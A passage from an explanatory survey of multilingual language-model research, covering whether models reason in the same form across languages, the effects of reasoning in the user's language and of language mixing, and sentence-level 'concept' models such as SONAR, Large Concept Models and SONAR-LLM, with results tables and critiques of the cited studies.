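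The case for keeping this dependence is that a model that ignored the language would still have to assume some country, probably the one that dominates its training data, as Zhong and colleagues saw in the middle layers of their models. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) calls this risk "cultural erasure" and weighs it against the benefits of transfer. Some questions are also partly about the language itself. For example, the polite way to address a manager differs between Japanese and English, even within the same office.

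A wrong guess about which country a question concerns does the most harm in law. A tenant in Texas who asks in Spanish about eviction needs Texas law, and could lose their home by relying on an answer based on Spanish law. A model could state which country it has assumed, or reply with a question about the location. Once the question names the place, the legal answer should not change with the language. Goldman and colleagues applied the same principle when their annotators changed "the supreme court" to "the Israeli supreme court" before translating a question.

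It may be hard to change a model's factual answers without changing its cultural ones. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tested several ways of shifting Gemma 3 12B's factual answers and checked whether these methods also affected its answers to culturally rooted questions. Giving the model a persona in the prompt worked best overall, and its effect carried over to those questions, while further training had narrower effects. Manev concludes that inconsistency arises at least partly because the model has more than one answer available and the language of the prompt influences which one it gives.

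## Does multi-step reasoning run in the same form whatever the language?

A model needs only one or two steps to recall a capital city, but a maths problem can take ten. An error at any step can make the answer wrong, so a model has more chances to go wrong in a language it knows poorly. The answer to a maths problem also doesn't depend on which country the question concerns.

Most of the models in this research are reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Such a model may reach the answer in its hidden states before writing it down. It may also reason in a different language from that of the question.

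### Answers that form before the model writes them

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three open models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They used two sets of problems in 11 languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Telugu. MGSM has 250 school maths problems, translated by hand from English. Multilingual AIME has much harder problems from an American maths competition. The test has four steps:

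1. Give the model a problem and start its reasoning with a phrase in the language of the problem, so that it continues in that language.
2. Cut the finished reasoning short, for example after the first 30% of its sentences.
3. Make the model give a number immediately.
4. Check whether the number is right, and whether it had already appeared in the sentences that were kept.

If the model gives the right answer before writing it anywhere, it must have done at least the last part of the work in its hidden states. The researchers combine the results in a latent reasoning score:

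score = ∫ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Here r is the share of the reasoning they kept, a(r) is the share of problems the model got right with that much reasoning, and g(r) is the share of those right answers that were already in the text. Suppose the model gets 60% of problems right with half its reasoning, and a third of those answers were already in the text. That point contributes 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The score is the average of these contributions over all the cutting points.

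| Latent reasoning score | MGSM, 7B model | MGSM, 32B model | AIME, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Thai | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Telugu | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Swahili | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The scores rise with model size and fall steeply as the problems get harder. They are also much lower in Swahili and Telugu, although the larger model narrows the gap in relative terms. The clearest evidence comes from removing the written reasoning entirely, because the 32B model still solved about a fifth of the MGSM problems at the first attempt in languages such as English, French and Chinese. Results with half the reasoning left are less clear, because the text may already contain every intermediate result except the last sum.

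Liu and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that the models rely more on written reasoning in Swahili. The score counts only right answers, so it is low wherever a model is often wrong. Dividing it by the average accuracy over all cutting points gives the share of right answers that came before the answer was in the text. For the 32B model, this is 0.53/0.75, or 71%, in English and 0.30/0.38, or 79%, in Swahili. So when the model gets a Swahili problem right, it depends no more on having written the answer first than it does in English.

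The score also depends on how a model writes. Nemotron-32B, which has the same base model as the 32B model above but was further trained differently, often states the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning and then keeps checking it. Its score is therefore lower in English (0.11) than in Swahili (0.18), although it solves far more problems in English.

### Remembered or worked out?

A model could also answer without reasoning because it saw the problem and its solution during training. To check for this, Liu and colleagues made two kinds of changes to the MGSM problems that each model had solved without reasoning in at least one of ten attempts.

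The first test changed one number in each problem so that the old answer would be wrong. Without written reasoning, the 32B model still gave the old answer for 32% of the English problems, 37% of the Swahili ones and 47% of the Japanese ones. With written reasoning, this fell to between 16% and 26% across the 11 languages. These figures somewhat overstate memorization, because about a tenth of the edits failed to change the answer. The second test reworded each problem without changing its meaning. Without written reasoning, the 32B model solved 81% of the reworded English problems and 83% of the Swahili ones, while the 7B model solved 70% and 45%.

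So the models have memorized some answers, but memory alone is unlikely to explain the results, since most answers changed when a number in the problem did. Whether the models solved the new problems correctly is less clear, because the first test measures only how often they repeated the old answer.

### Similar processing, unequal results

Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer through the layers. The lens's bias toward English words matters less here, because the answer is a number written the same way in all 11 languages. Within each model, the curves had nearly the same shape in every language. This is weak evidence that the languages share a method of solving problems, because different calculations could also produce similar curves. The researchers didn't patch states between languages to test whether the method is shared.

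They then compared the hidden states for each problem with those for its English version. German states were close to the English ones whether or not the answer was right. Thai states were closer when the answer was right, and Swahili states were less close in either case. Liu and colleagues describe this pattern as a reasoning pathway centred on English. The pattern could also mean that the model represents problems more precisely in languages in which it is more proficient, and it is most proficient in English.

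Scores can differ widely despite the shared curves, because a model can apply the same method to a misread question. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) show Qwen3-4B working on a Swahili problem about oranges. Its output calls the problem confusing and omits the condition that one orange is bad, so the answer would be wrong even if every later step were the same as in English.

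### More time to reason in English

Most open reasoning models write their reasoning in English even when they answer in another language. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reasoned in English 91 to 99% of the time on one multilingual test. One exception, a large Qwen 3 model, reasoned entirely in the language of the question, though this didn't improve its scores.

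Training a model on English reasoning can improve its answers in other languages. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested the s1 models, which are Qwen2.5 models trained further on just 1,000 examples of English reasoning in maths and science. Raising the limit on reasoning from 500 tokens to 8,000 increased the 14B version's accuracy on MGSM in the ten languages other than English by 9.4 percentage points, while the 1.5B version gained only 1.8. At the higher limit, the 14B version solved 57% of the Swahili problems, compared with 40% for the original Qwen2.5 model.

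At least 92.5% of the sentences in the reasoning were entirely in English. Most of the others quoted a phrase from the question and discussed it. For one Japanese problem, about the fibre needed for a robe, the model quoted the words for "half of that" and worked out what "that" referred to. It then noted that a slightly different Japanese phrase would have led to a different answer. So it was still reading the Japanese fairly closely as it reasoned, rather than relying only on an initial translation.

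The benefit was mostly limited to maths and science. In medicine, raising the limit to 8,000 tokens lowered accuracy by two points, and on an English test of food customs around the world, more reasoning made the answers worse. Extra reasoning doesn't seem to be a skill that a model can apply to any subject.

### Reasoning in the user's language

Users who can't read English can't check a model's reasoning when it's in English. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, measured the downsides of having models reason in other languages. They gave six open models 370 maths and science questions in 11 languages and told them which language to reason in, but the models often used a different one. When given questions in French and told to reason in French, a 32B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output reasoned in English 97% of the time. When the language was Japanese,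 it mostly reasoned in Chinese.

The researchers then wrote the first sentence of the reasoning themselves in the requested language, such as the French for "By request, I will start thinking in French". This worked far better, but accuracy fell on the harder questions. The table gives averages for the same 32B model, the only one of the six whose accuracy didn't also fall on school maths.

| | In the requested language: instruction only | With the opening sentence | Right answers: instruction only | With the opening sentence |
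|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths) | 46% | 98% | 26% | 17% |
| GPQA (hard science) | 42% | 97% | 40% | 33% |
| MGSM (school maths) | 94% | 99% | 70% | 72% |

Some of the loss may come from the method, because the opening sentence leads the model to write a kind of text it rarely saw in training. Qi and colleagues trained a 7B model on as few as 100 examples of reasoning in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then kept to the language better but still lost accuracy.

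More thorough training reduces the accuracy lost when a model reasons in the user's language. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, trained two reasoning models from the same 3.35-billion-parameter base. One learned to reason in the user's language from reasoning examples in 45 languages, most of them translated from English. The other was trained on the same material with all the reasoning in English. The first model reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time on all six tests. On five of them, its accuracy in languages other than English was at most about three points below that of the English reasoner. By comparison, forcing Qwen3.5-4B to reason in the user's language lowered its accuracy by about 12 points on both competition maths and open-ended writing.

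The sixth test was PolyMath, a set of harder maths problems:

| PolyMath accuracy | English questions | Questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to reason in English | 17.3% | 18.6% |
| Trained to reason in the user's language | 16.9% | 11.1% |

The English reasoner did about as well in the other languages as in English, so it must have understood the questions well enough. The gap appeared only when the model had to reason in those languages. But the translated training examples may have contained errors, which would do the most damage in long calculations, and Mofakhami and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning would have helped on this test. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a right answer.)

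The ability also extended to languages in which the model had seen no reasoning examples. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on reasoning in ten languages was more likely than models trained on one or two to reason in the language of the question, even when that language was not among the ten. This is evidence that a model can learn to reason in the language of the question as a general rule. It is weaker evidence for the broader conclusion that Mofakhami and colleagues draw, that reasoning is largely independent of language.

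The best reasoning in some languages may not be a translation of the best reasoning in English. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) measured 16 features of written reasoning in ten languages. Most of the features were associated with correct answers overall, but the strength of the association varied by language, and for some languages the association reversed.

### Why models mix languages

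Reasoning models sometimes switch languages partway through. Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, often saw a switch to English even when the prompt was entirely in another language. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared models at different stages of development and traced the mixing of English and Chinese mainly to reinforcement learning. This makes sense if the training rewards only the final answer, since it then doesn't reward staying in one language, and the model will tend to use whichever words have led to right answers. Kang and colleagues cite work that gives the same explanation for why some models drift back to English during training.

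Language mixing seems to follow a model's existing preferences. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the languages in a model's written reasoning match the ones it favours internally, which for many models means English.

Suppressing language mixing can lower accuracy. DeepSeek gave R1 an extra reward for keeping to one language, and reported less mixing but slightly worse performance. *The Impact of Language Mixing* found that answers to 500 maths problems were more accurate when the model could mix English and Chinese than when it was restricted to one language. Mixing was also more common on harder questions. The researchers call mixing a deliberate strategy, but that claim is too strong, because the restriction may hurt accuracy simply by blocking the word the model was about to write, even if switching languages had no benefit. Other work reports that logical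 reasoning is more accurate without mixing.

In their next, more persuasive experiment, the researchers trained a probe to predict whether each possible language switch would help, and used it to decide when to let the model switch. This did better on all their tests than keeping the model to one language. Some switches therefore seem to help and others to hurt, so banning them all would probably lower accuracy somewhat.

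### Removing the language from the hidden states

If reasoning itself doesn't depend on language, removing the information about language from the hidden states should do it no harm, and might even help. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tried this on ten open models in 11 languages. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states for questions in each language and found the main directions in which the averages differed. If M is a table with these directions as its columns, the operation is

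h(new) = h − λ M Mᵀ h

where λ sets how much to remove. In the earlier toy example, the state for *Buch* was (4, 1, 2, 1), with the last two numbers representing German. Removing them with λ = 1 leaves (4, 1, 0, 0). A negative λ strengthens the language part instead.

Removing the language part raised average accuracy on MGSM in all ten models, by between 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points. The gains were often larger on tests of common sense and general knowledge. For example, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the common-sense test rose from 68% to 74%. Strengthening the language part lowered accuracy. On one 3B model, removing it worked almost as well on average as reinforcement learning on translated maths problems. In Bengali, however, removal raised the score only from 35% to 41%, compared with 53% for reinforcement learning.

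Removing the language part from the lower and middle layers mostly improved accuracy without changing the output language, but removing it from the upper layers made the models much less likely to reason or answer in the right language. For the main tests, Zhao and colleagues therefore removed it in the middle layers and put it back higher up. The difference between layers fits the three-stage account.

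But the removal moved the hidden states for other languages towards the English ones, which hardly changed. The more the researchers removed, the more often the models answered in English. Like the push towards English that Qian and Scherrer found, this suggests that the models default to English when nothing indicates another language.

Accuracy also rose in English, in one model from 79% to 85%. If the problem were that other languages interfere with reasoning, English should have gained little or nothing. Some of the gains for single languages are small in absolute terms. One model doubled its Swahili score, but only from 8 problems to 16 out of 250.

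*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) re-examined this kind of removal and found that a simple probe could still identify the language. The edit that appeared to improve reasoning most also made the model stop using the requested language. Changing the prompt had a similar effect, and an explicit instruction could reverse it. The improvement may therefore come from switching to an easier language rather than from reasoning without language.

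That is a good explanation for why accuracy rose as Zhao and colleagues removed more of the language part, since their models also switched to English more often. It is less convincing for their main results, where the share of answers in the right language stayed about the same or rose. The accuracy gains there are smaller, and part of them remains unexplained.

Another experiment keeps the user's language throughout. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) trained separate models from the same 8B base to reason in different languages. The researchers then copied a block of middle layers from the English model into the others, such as the French one. The combined model still reasoned in French, and the performance gap between it and a model reasoning in English narrowed. This is better evidence that what the middle layers do is useful in several languages, because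 a switch to English can't explain the improvement. But the models shared a base, so their layers would be unusually easy to exchange.

### Misread questions or reasoning tied to English?

The gap between languages has two main explanations. A model may misunderstand the question, or it may understand the question but reason less well outside English.

Kang and colleagues tested the first by starting the model's reasoning with a correct English translation of the question, presented as the model's own understanding. On easy maths problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 29% to 88% in Swahili and from 70% to 88% in Telugu, while in English it stayed at about 95%. On competition problems, the Swahili score rose from 29% to 50%, close to the English score of 55%. Taking the answer from the reasoning instead of the final response made little difference, so the model lost few correct answers between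 the two. This contrasts with the word-translation tests in the last section, probably because a number is easy to write in any language.

Recognising English problems from training can't explain much of the model's gain. The correct translations came from the test itself, so the model might have seen them before, but machine translations worked nearly as well in Swahili, raising accuracy to 85%.

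Researchers trained a small network to detect from the model's hidden states when it had misunderstood a question, and translated only those questions. Translating about a fifth of the questions this way raised average accuracy from 81% to 88%, compared with 89% for translating all of them. In Swahili, however, the method translated 86% of the questions. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) instead trains the model itself to call a translation program when it needs one.

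This doesn't rule out the second explanation, because the models in the study reasoned in English. Kang and colleagues define understanding as the ability to express the question's meaning in that English reasoning. A model that could reason directly from a Swahili question might not need to translate it.

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* separates the two better, because the researchers varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning independently. These are the results for the 14B model on MGSM:

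| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 94% | 84% |
| Question in Swahili | 60% | 44% |

Once the model has understood a school maths problem, it can work through it in most languages. Putting the question into Swahili lowered the score by about 35 points, while putting only the reasoning into Swahili lowered it by about 10. The drops for Telugu were nearly the same. When the question was in English, reasoning in any of the other eight languages barely changed the score, and reasoning in Chinese did slightly better than reasoning in English.

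The language of the reasoning matters more on harder problems. In five of the six models that Qi and colleagues tested, forcing the model to reason in a particular language lowered scores more on competition maths than on school maths, and the PolyMath gap appeared only in the model that reasoned in the user's language. If writing the steps in a poorly known language causes these errors, models that don't write their steps should have an advantage in such languages. In *Is continuous CoT better suited for multi-lingual reasoning?*, Bashir, Shomali and colleagues (2026) report this advantage for models that keep their intermediate steps in hidden states, though on fairly easy tests in only five languages.

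When a model answers a Swahili question by reasoning in English, the main risk is that it has misread the question, and a better translation would remove most of that risk. When the model reasons in Swahili, hard problems bring a second risk that a better translation of the question would not remove. Both risks may be smaller in the strongest current models. The tests that cut, translated or edited the reasoning mostly used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, partly because companies that offer models only through their own platforms don't usually let outsiders change the reasoning.

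## Can a model be built to predict meanings instead of words?

Ordinary language models develop shared concepts as a by-product of learning to predict tokens. Researchers at Meta built a model that predicts the meaning of the next sentence instead of the next token. It receives a document as a series of sentence meanings, each represented by a list of numbers, and a separate program converts sentences into these numbers and back. The design resembles the old interlingual translators, except that its interlingua was learned in training.

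### One vector for a sentence in 200 languages

The conversion program, *SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023), came first. It started from a translation model with an encoder, which reads text, and a decoder, which writes it. The original decoder could use the encoder's hidden state for every token. *SONAR* averages those hidden states into a single vector (a list of 1,024 numbers) and gives the decoder only that vector. This vector, called a sentence embedding, has the same length whether the sentence has three words or forty. One encoder and one decoder cover 200 languages.

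Training on translation gives the encoder a reason to ignore the input language. If the decoder has to write the same English sentence from a French vector and a Spanish one, its task is easier when the two vectors are similar. But a large decoder can also learn to turn two distant vectors into the same sentence. Duquenne and colleagues therefore trained SONAR on a combination of three errors:

error = translation + 0.1 × distance + 0.01 × denoising

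The distance term is the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. The denoising term measures how badly the model restores a corrupted sentence in its own language, which helps the encoder keep details.

The denoising term has a small weight because exact copying conflicts with neutrality. The table shows averages over the 200 languages, with BLEU scores for copying and translation. To measure the search error, the researchers looked for a sentence's English translation among candidates that included altered versions, such as one with a different name or number, and counted how often the nearest vector belonged to the wrong sentence.

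| Training | Copying | Translation into English | Search error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 33.2 | 19.6% |
| Translation and exact copying | 94.6 | 17.6 | 65.7% |
| SONAR, with extra decoder training | 41.7 | 32.7 | 15.2% |
| Original translation model | 39.0 | 35.2 | 49.6% |

When training rewarded exact copying, the vectors stored nearly the whole text, but translations of the same sentence no longer had similar vectors. SONAR's vectors preserve meaning better than wording. In one example, a professor "cautioned" that some research was in its "early days". After SONAR encoded the sentence as a vector and decoded it, he "warned" that the research was in its "early stages", and his name and university were unchanged. Encoding each sentence as a single vector lowered scores for translation into English by only 2.5 BLEU points.

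### Why squared error predicts a midpoint

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built on top of SONAR, which the researchers left unchanged. To summarize a Swahili article, the system splits it into sentences and encodes each one as a vector. From these vectors, the Large Concept Model (LCM) predicts the vectors of the summary one at a time. The decoder can then write the summary in Swahili, or in any other language it supports, without running the LCM again. The LCM is not given the article's language. The researchers call each vector a "concept", although it represents a whole sentence rather than a single idea such as "book".

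The simplest version of the LCM learned by minimizing the squared distance between its prediction x̂ and the vector x of the sentence that actually came next:

error = ‖x̂ − x‖²

This works badly when a text can continue in more than one way. Suppose that after "Mia opened the door", half of all stories continue with "Her brother was waiting outside", whose vector is a = (4, 0). The other half continue with "The street was empty", whose vector is b = (0, 4). The average error is then

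½‖x̂ − a‖² + ½‖x̂ − b‖² = ‖x̂ − (a + b)/2‖² + ¼‖a − b‖²

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, so the error is lowest at the midpoint, (2, 2). Predicting either real sentence gives an average error of 16, while predicting the midpoint gives 8, even though no story continues that way. The decoder might turn (2, 2) into a third sentence or nonsense. An ordinary language model avoids this problem by picking one of the possible tokens instead of averaging them.

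### How diffusion chooses a sentence

Diffusion, a method behind many image generators, lets the LCM settle on one of the two sentences. During training, the researchers mix the true next vector x with random noise ε,

noisy vector = αx + σε, where α² + σ² = 1

and the LCM learns to recover x from the noisy vector and the preceding sentences. To produce a new sentence, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over about 40 steps.

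The error is still a squared distance, so the best prediction at each step is still an average. But the noisy vector now contains a hint, and the average shifts towards the sentence that fits the hint better. For Mia's story, the best predictions would be:

| Share of signal (α²) | Example of a noisy vector | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | (2, 2) |
| 0.05 | (0.6, 0.2) | (2.4, 1.6) |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 1.0) | (4.0, 0.0) |

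By the last row, the model has settled on the brother. Different starting noise could have led it to the empty street.

The test results fit this explanation. On web text, the squared-error version's predictions were closer to the true next vector than those of a diffusion version (a distance of 0.204 against 0.265). But when the researchers decoded the predictions into words and encoded them again, both versions were 0.261 away. The decoder had presumably moved the squared-error version's in-between vectors to the nearest real sentence, which was no closer to the right one than the diffusion version's was.

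Barrault and colleagues also tried rounding each vector to a series of entries from learned lists, called codebooks, and predicting those entries. They compared all the versions with an ordinary language model trained on the same English text, using each model to write short stories. The ordinary model had about 1.4 billion parameters, and the others had about 1.6 billion. ROUGE-L measures, from 0 to 100, how much of a reference text's wording a model reproduces in the same order. Another program rated the stories' coherence from 0 to 1.

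| | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| LCM, squared error | 23.7 | 0.48 |
| LCM, codebooks (better of two) | 30.9 | 0.85 |
| LCM, diffusion (two designs) | 33.4–33.6 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Ordinary language model | 34.9 | 0.98 |

Diffusion solved most of the problem, but the ordinary model was still slightly better on both measures.

### The larger model

The researchers scaled up one diffusion design to 7 billion parameters and trained it on 142 billion sentences, or about 2.7 trillion tokens. They then trained it further to follow instructions and compared it with ordinary models of similar size on two sets of English news articles. Automatic classifiers rated fluency and coverage of the main ideas from 0 to 1.

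| | ROUGE-L | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | |
| LCM | 36.5 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.1 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Human-written summary | – | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| **XSum** | | | |
| LCM | 23.7 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Human-written summary | – | 0.99 | 0.42 |

The LCM came closest to the wording of the reference summaries but had the lowest ratings for fluency and coverage. Barrault and colleagues suspect that the classifiers give higher scores to text written by language models, since human summaries mostly scored below Llama's too. This may partly explain the LCM's low ratings, but it also scored below the human summaries on all four ratings.

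The LCM had mixed results on longer texts. When shortening documents of about 5,000 words to a tenth of their length, it scored 29.4 on ROUGE-L, about the same as Google's Gemma 7B but far below Llama's 42.9. When expanding a CNN/DailyMail summary into a full article, it received a fluency rating of 0.47, while the ordinary models scored at least 0.84.

### Summaries in languages the LCM never saw

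Barrault and colleagues trained the LCM only on English, then tested whether it could summarize news in 41 other languages. SONAR had already learned those languages, so they were new only to the part that predicts vectors. In English, the LCM scored 23.5 on ROUGE-L and Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.7. Across the six languages in the test that both systems officially support, the LCM averaged 20.2 and Llama averaged 19.7.

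But the LCM's whole advantage comes from English, the language it trained on. In the other five languages, both models average about 19.5. That tie is still impressive, because Llama's developers had trained it to follow instructions in all five. The LCM also scored 30.4 in Vietnamese and above 20 in Burmese, Hausa, Welsh and Southern Pashto, none of which Llama officially supports. Scores for different languages aren't directly comparable, because ROUGE depends on how a program splits text into words.

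This comparison leaves out an obvious competitor, an ordinary model that translates the article into English, summarizes it and translates the summary back. The LCM does something similar without writing the English in between. It may beat Llama in Hausa only because SONAR is better at Hausa than Llama is. The LCM would have to beat a good translator combined with a good English summarizer to show that predicting language-neutral vectors is itself an advantage.

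The separation between the LCM and its converters does seem real, though. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* describes an encoder that maps images and video into SONAR's space. The LCM could handle the resulting visual concepts without further training, although it had been trained only on English text.

### How much fits into a sentence vector?

A list of 1,024 numbers has enough room for everything in most sentences. Meta stored each number with 16 bits, so a vector has 16,384 bits, enough for about 2,000 characters of plain text at 8 bits each. The average sentence in the LCM's training data had 88 characters. The version of SONAR trained on exact copying returned its input almost word for word, though a fixed-length vector must eventually run out of space as texts get longer.

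The information lost therefore depends mainly on what training rewards. A language-neutral vector has to drop some of the wording, because languages differ in wording. The losses may also vary by language. Barrault and colleagues measured a copying score of about 80 for English, compared with SONAR's earlier average of 42 over 200 languages, although the two tests differed somewhat.

SONAR could lose distinctions such as the one between *fleuve* and *rivière*. It learned to translate into and out of English, so its training pulls French sentences with either word towards the same English sentence about a river. The denoising term helps keep the French sentences distinct, but it has a weight of only 0.01. Average scores can't show whether SONAR preserves such distinctions.

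A small error in a vector can destroy the information it contains, even when that information is complete. Barrault and colleagues call such vectors fragile. They added noise to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text and compared the decoded text with the originals. The most fragile 5% typically contained links, references, identification codes, numbers or a mixture of languages. Long sentences were more fragile than short ones, and technical phrases could be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length.

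This matters because the LCM's predictions are never exact. A small error might harmlessly change "warned" to "cautioned", but it might also change a date. The researchers warn that fragile sentences may contain factual errors. Training the decoder on noisy vectors made it much more robust, so some of the fragility comes from the decoder rather than the space itself.

### A sentence is an awkward unit

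The LCM represents each sentence as one vector, whether the sentence is a one-word reply or makes three separate claims. Its developers split long sentences at about 200 characters, but they acknowledge that this doesn't necessarily separate the ideas. Most sentences in a large collection of text are unique, so the LCM rarely trains on the same target twice, while an ordinary model trains on common tokens constantly.

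The larger unit saves computation on long documents because the LCM processes each sentence as one vector, while an ordinary model processes perhaps 20 or 30 tokens. The researchers estimate on theoretical grounds that an ordinary model uses less computation only when sentences are shorter than about ten tokens. They also added a unit above the sentence by having a model predict a short description of the next paragraph before writing it. This raised the model's coherence rating from 2.74 to 2.82 out of 5.

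Barrault and colleagues describe the LCM as reasoning at an abstract level, but they tested it on stories, summaries and expanded summaries, none of which required a long chain of dependent steps. They also note that diffusion lacks the direct comparison between possible answers that next-token training provides, which they consider important for multiple-choice questions, maths and code. The LCM therefore shows that a model can select and arrange content in a largely language-neutral form, but not that it can solve a competition maths problem in that form.

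### Predicting vectors, learning from words

Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, kept SONAR's vectors but changed how the model learns from its mistakes. Their model predicts a vector, and SONAR's decoder uses it to assign probabilities to the tokens of the next sentence. Training then minimizes

error = −Σ log p(tokenᵢ | predicted vector, earlier tokens of the sentence)

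summed over the tokens of the real sentence. The decoder is frozen, meaning that its own parameters don't change, but the training procedure can still calculate through it how the vector should move.

This removes the reward for predicting a meaningless midpoint. If the decoder turns (2, 2) into a sentence that never follows "Mia opened the door", it gives both real continuations a low probability, and the error is high. The error is lower for a vector from which the decoder could produce either continuation, if one exists. The model also produces each vector in a single step, without diffusion.

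Dragunov and colleagues trained SONAR-LLM, both kinds of LCM and an ordinary Llama-style model on simple children's stories. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated the stories they wrote out of 10. For ROUGE-L, the models had to write only the third sentence of a story. These are the results for the largest versions, with 900 million parameters in the ordinary model:

| | Grammar | Consistency | Plot | ROUGE-L |
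|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCM, squared error | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 26.1 |
| LCM, diffusion | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 31.2 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 39.4 |
| Ordinary language model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 39.4 |

Learning from words helped a great deal. SONAR-LLM matched the ordinary model on single sentences but fell behind on whole stories, perhaps because each new vector builds on earlier ones that were slightly wrong. In a later test with 1.3-billion-parameter models, it scored 18.5 on XSum summaries, against 20.2 for the ordinary model and 12.0 for the diffusion LCM. It trailed the ordinary model by more on CNN/DailyMail, 15.5 to 19.3, where good summaries reuse more of the article's wording.

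In another experiment, the model had to find a number in a long text and repeat it exactly. It succeeded 21.6% of the time with the decoder frozen and 41% when the researchers trained the decoder as well. The vectors could evidently carry more information about the numbers than the original decoder could extract. Training the decoder made no clear difference to summaries.

Dragunov and colleagues calculate that SONAR-LLM needs less computation than an ordinary model once a text exceeds about 4,096 tokens. But they assume 60 tokens per sentence, while the average in Meta's training data was 27, so the real threshold is probably higher. They trained and tested SONAR-LLM on English texts, so although it could in principle write in SONAR's other languages, their results don't show how well.

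### Units learned inside the model

SONAR's space was finished before anyone trained a model to predict in it, so it may not suit prediction. Other researchers let a model learn its larger units during training.

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents ConceptLM, whose "concepts" are groups of four tokens. The model averages the four tokens' hidden states, cuts the average into segments, and matches each segment to the nearest of 64 learned entries, which together form a vocabulary of concepts. It then predicts the next concept as a weighted mixture of entries and adds the mixture to its hidden states before predicting the next tokens.

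ConceptLM also uses squared error for its concepts, so its predicted concepts should drift towards an average when several continuations are likely. This does less harm than in the LCM because the concept only guides the choice of words, and the model still gives every possible next token its own probability.

For a fair comparison, Liu and colleagues gave an ordinary GPT-2 model two extra layers so that it had about as many parameters as ConceptLM. They also included ContextLM, an earlier model that compresses groups of tokens but has no separate training objective for predicting concepts. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. These are the results for the 774-million-parameter design:

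| | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with extra layers | 15.89 | 42.8% |
| ContextLM | 15.41 | 43.9% |
| ConceptLM | 15.20 | 44.0% |

ConceptLM is more accurate than the matched baseline, but ContextLM achieves nearly the same gain. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore seems to come from working with groups of tokens rather than from predicting concepts explicitly. When the researchers added concepts to Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens, it scored an average of 0.4 points higher on four tests than its ordinary counterpart.

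*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) describes Thought Gestalt, a model that uses whole sentences as units but doesn't predict their vectors. It writes one sentence at a time, with access to the individual tokens of the current sentence but only to vectors, up to 40 of them, for earlier sentences. The vectors have no separate training error, but when the model predicts a later word badly, training also adjusts the parameters that produced the earlier sentence vectors.

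Thought Gestalt, with 85 million parameters and trained on 50 million tokens of English Wikipedia, reached a perplexity of 23.2, compared with 24.0 for a matched GPT-2. GPT-2 would have needed 5 to 8% more data to match it. The advantage shrank when the researchers replaced sentences with stretches of a fixed number of tokens, so sentence boundaries seem to be useful, at least at this very small scale. Language models also often learn that A is B without learning that B is A. In a test of this weakness about fathers and sons, Thought Gestalt learned the reverse direction faster than GPT-2.

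The units in ConceptLM and Thought Gestalt may not be neutral between languages. SONAR's vectors are largely neutral because its training pulled translations together, but neither of these models is trained that way. ConceptLM groups four tokens at a time, which may cover a whole phrase in English but only one long word in Finnish, so its groups wouldn't line up across a translation. Thought Gestalt's vectors keep whatever helps to predict the following words, which in a multilingual model would include the language of the text.

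Both models might still develop shared concepts if they learned from many languages, as ordinary models do. But Liu and colleagues used mostly English text, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland used only English, and neither group reports testing whether a sentence and its translation get similar units. Researchers could test this with activation patching. They could train Thought Gestalt on French and English, replace an English sentence's vector with that of its French translation, and see whether the model continues the story in the same way and in English.

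## Does a shared space make it easier to support a new language?

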